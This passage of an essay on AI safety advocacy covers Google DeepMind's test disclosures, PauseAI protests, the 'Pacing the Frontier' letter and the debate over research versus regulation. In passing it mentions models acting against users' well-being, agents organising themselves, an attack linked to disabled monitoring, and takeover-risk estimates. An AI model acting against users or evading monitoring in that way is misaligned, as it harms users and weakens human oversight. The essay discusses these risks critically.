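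A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) said that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode had helped to test the company's models, including Gemini 3. This partly met the demand for names, but Google did not give the exact dates of the tests. As for a timetable, Google had said in April 2025 that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", according to Fortune. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows when the company last updated each card but doesn't commit it to a date for the next one.

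Under the same agreement, Google and UK AISI plan new research on monitoring a model's chain of thought and on "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but acts against the user's well-being. The second subject is close to the neglected work on dependence. But the campaigners had not asked for it, and Google had been working with the institute since 2023, so there is little reason to think the protest led to it.

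The campaign depended on Google having made a precise promise. Google had signed a public commitment, so the campaigners could demand that it publish the tests it said it had already done. They had no comparable promise to cite for a study that Google had never agreed to do.

Google's rivals had similar lapses. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool also came 22 days late, and xAI had released Grok 4 in July without any report. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group picked Google because its AI laboratory was nearby. He also said that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation.

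Other protesters asked for far more. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing towards more powerful AI, and those in London asked Hassabis to promise publicly to stop if his competitors did. They ended their strikes without getting that promise. Hassabis has since said, according to the Future of Life Institute, that he would support a pause, but only if the other leading companies stopped too. No evidence connects his statement to the strikes.

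### Pacing the Frontier

In an open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324 signatories. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune (2026)).

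The letter is a request for research. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare the means to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nobody has a reliable method for defining and verifying a limit on that development. If the United States and China agreed that no company would let AI systems run more than half of its model development, for example, someone would have to define "half", measure it inside each company, and convince both governments that nobody was cheating, without revealing how the models work.

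Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories turned to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whether or not the other stops, although both would prefer that everyone stopped. Public shaming can't solve this, because a company that gives in to it falls behind those that don't.

Calling this outside pressure is odd, though, because Amodei and Pachocki help decide what their companies study and could assign people to these tools without waiting for the US government. Anthropic's budget for embedded evaluation suggests that money is not the obstacle there. An international agreement needs governments, but research on how to measure automated AI development can proceed without them. METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI to develop new models is an example of such research.

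The federal government has since set up its task force on AI's risks and opportunities, and the companies have signed the White House Accord. An auditor under the Accord might one day check how fast a company is automating its research. But the Accord covers control of individual companies' models, contains no mechanism for slowing the whole industry, and is not international. It is hard to count either step as the effort that the signatories asked for. The task force's report is due in early 2027 and could still recommend funding the tools.

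### Whether research is the right demand

People who worry about AI disagree over whether to demand more safety research, less research on capabilities, or political action on what is already known.

Supporters of more safety research can point out that a government determined to make AI safe would not yet know what to require. Nobody has shown how to control a system much smarter than people. The EU code calls for state-of-the-art methods, but few methods exist for addressing emotional dependence or large groups of agents. A slowdown would also achieve little if nobody used the extra time to learn how to make the next models safe.

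The best reply is that companies neglect methods they already have. OpenAI, for example, had not switched on its own monitoring software for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites a rating by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company scores 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use at any of its rivals would score 59%. Gaining those 24 points would require no new discoveries, but the remaining 41 may well require some, so the figures support both sides.

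Campaigners for a pause argue that AI development moves too fast for safety research to keep up. The trial with laboratory novices was out of date by the time its results appeared, and more funding would not have sped up the cells the participants were growing. If safety studies take a year and new models arrive every few months, the campaigners argue, researchers can catch up only if development slows.

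A company that paused alone might hand the lead to a less careful one, and a pause that everyone observes needs the kind of verification tools that "Pacing the Frontier" calls for. Some safety research also needs the latest models. Researchers could study how OpenAI's agents organised themselves, for example, but weaker agents might never have done so.

Safety research might even make matters worse. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is the probability of a catastrophe) argues that each new safety test takes time and computing power, so only cautious companies will adopt it unless a law requires it. They will then fall behind reckless companies, whose better models attract more investment and help to build still better models. The post concludes that the research makes a reckless company more likely to lead the field.

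The post also lists objections. Cheap safety methods might spread to every company, business customers might prefer safer suppliers, and reckless companies might suffer accidents that set them back. The last objection has some support, since OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. The post concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, which suggests that caution has not held companies back much so far. The weakened pause promises indicate that a cautious company under pressure may instead lower its standards and keep up, in which case the research would neither slow it down nor make it much safer.

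CeSIA's head wants campaigners to spend more of their effort persuading policymakers. He cites Greenblatt's tentative estimate that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, although Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of the benefit. These numbers are educated guesses, and CeSIA's head warns that he has an interest in the conclusion because his organisation works to persuade policymakers. He counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

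He accepts that open questions need more research, but thinks that for risks people already understand, "further study becomes a form of avoidance". The Great Lakes chlorine dispute, which involved science that could not be done, gives his view some support. A company or a minister can sound responsible by calling for research while changing nothing.

Research can delay action when a company may carry on until somebody proves harm, because the company benefits from every year the research takes. A company that has to wait until somebody has shown that its product is safe has a strong reason to get the research done. The parents of Mathias Habib sought such a requirement when they asked a court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until independent experts had verified its safety. So did PauseAI, whose proposed moratorium would last until companies can make advanced systems safe. These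 demands would remove much of the disagreement over whether research delays action, but they are much harder to win than a request for a report.

### Public concern about AI

Campaigners would have more influence over politicians if voters cared about the subject. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a public that is worried but not yet mobilised. Growing numbers of people tell pollsters they are concerned about AI. Few name it among the issues that matter most, such as inflation, immigration, jobs and health care, but the number who do is rising quickly. People who worry about AI are somewhat more concerned about near-term harms than catastrophes.

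CeSIA's head counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and only around three who push for safety even when it harms their own interests. He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. Cyber risks came up in 518 of them, biological risks in 32 and the word "takeover" in one. Searching for single words misses submissions that describe the same danger differently, but the gap between 518 and 32 is too large for word choice alone to explain.

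Hess's mobilised publics need not be majorities, and several small ones exist. Families have organised around suicides and delusions, and company employees have organised around the pace of development. The families' cause is closer to what most voters worry about. According to CeSIA's head, the last G7 prioritised child safety above other AI risks, and the ministers' declaration left out loss of control. This attention to child safety could help researchers who want to study how chatbots affect young people. But politicians who want to protect children can also vote for an age limit, which requires no new research.
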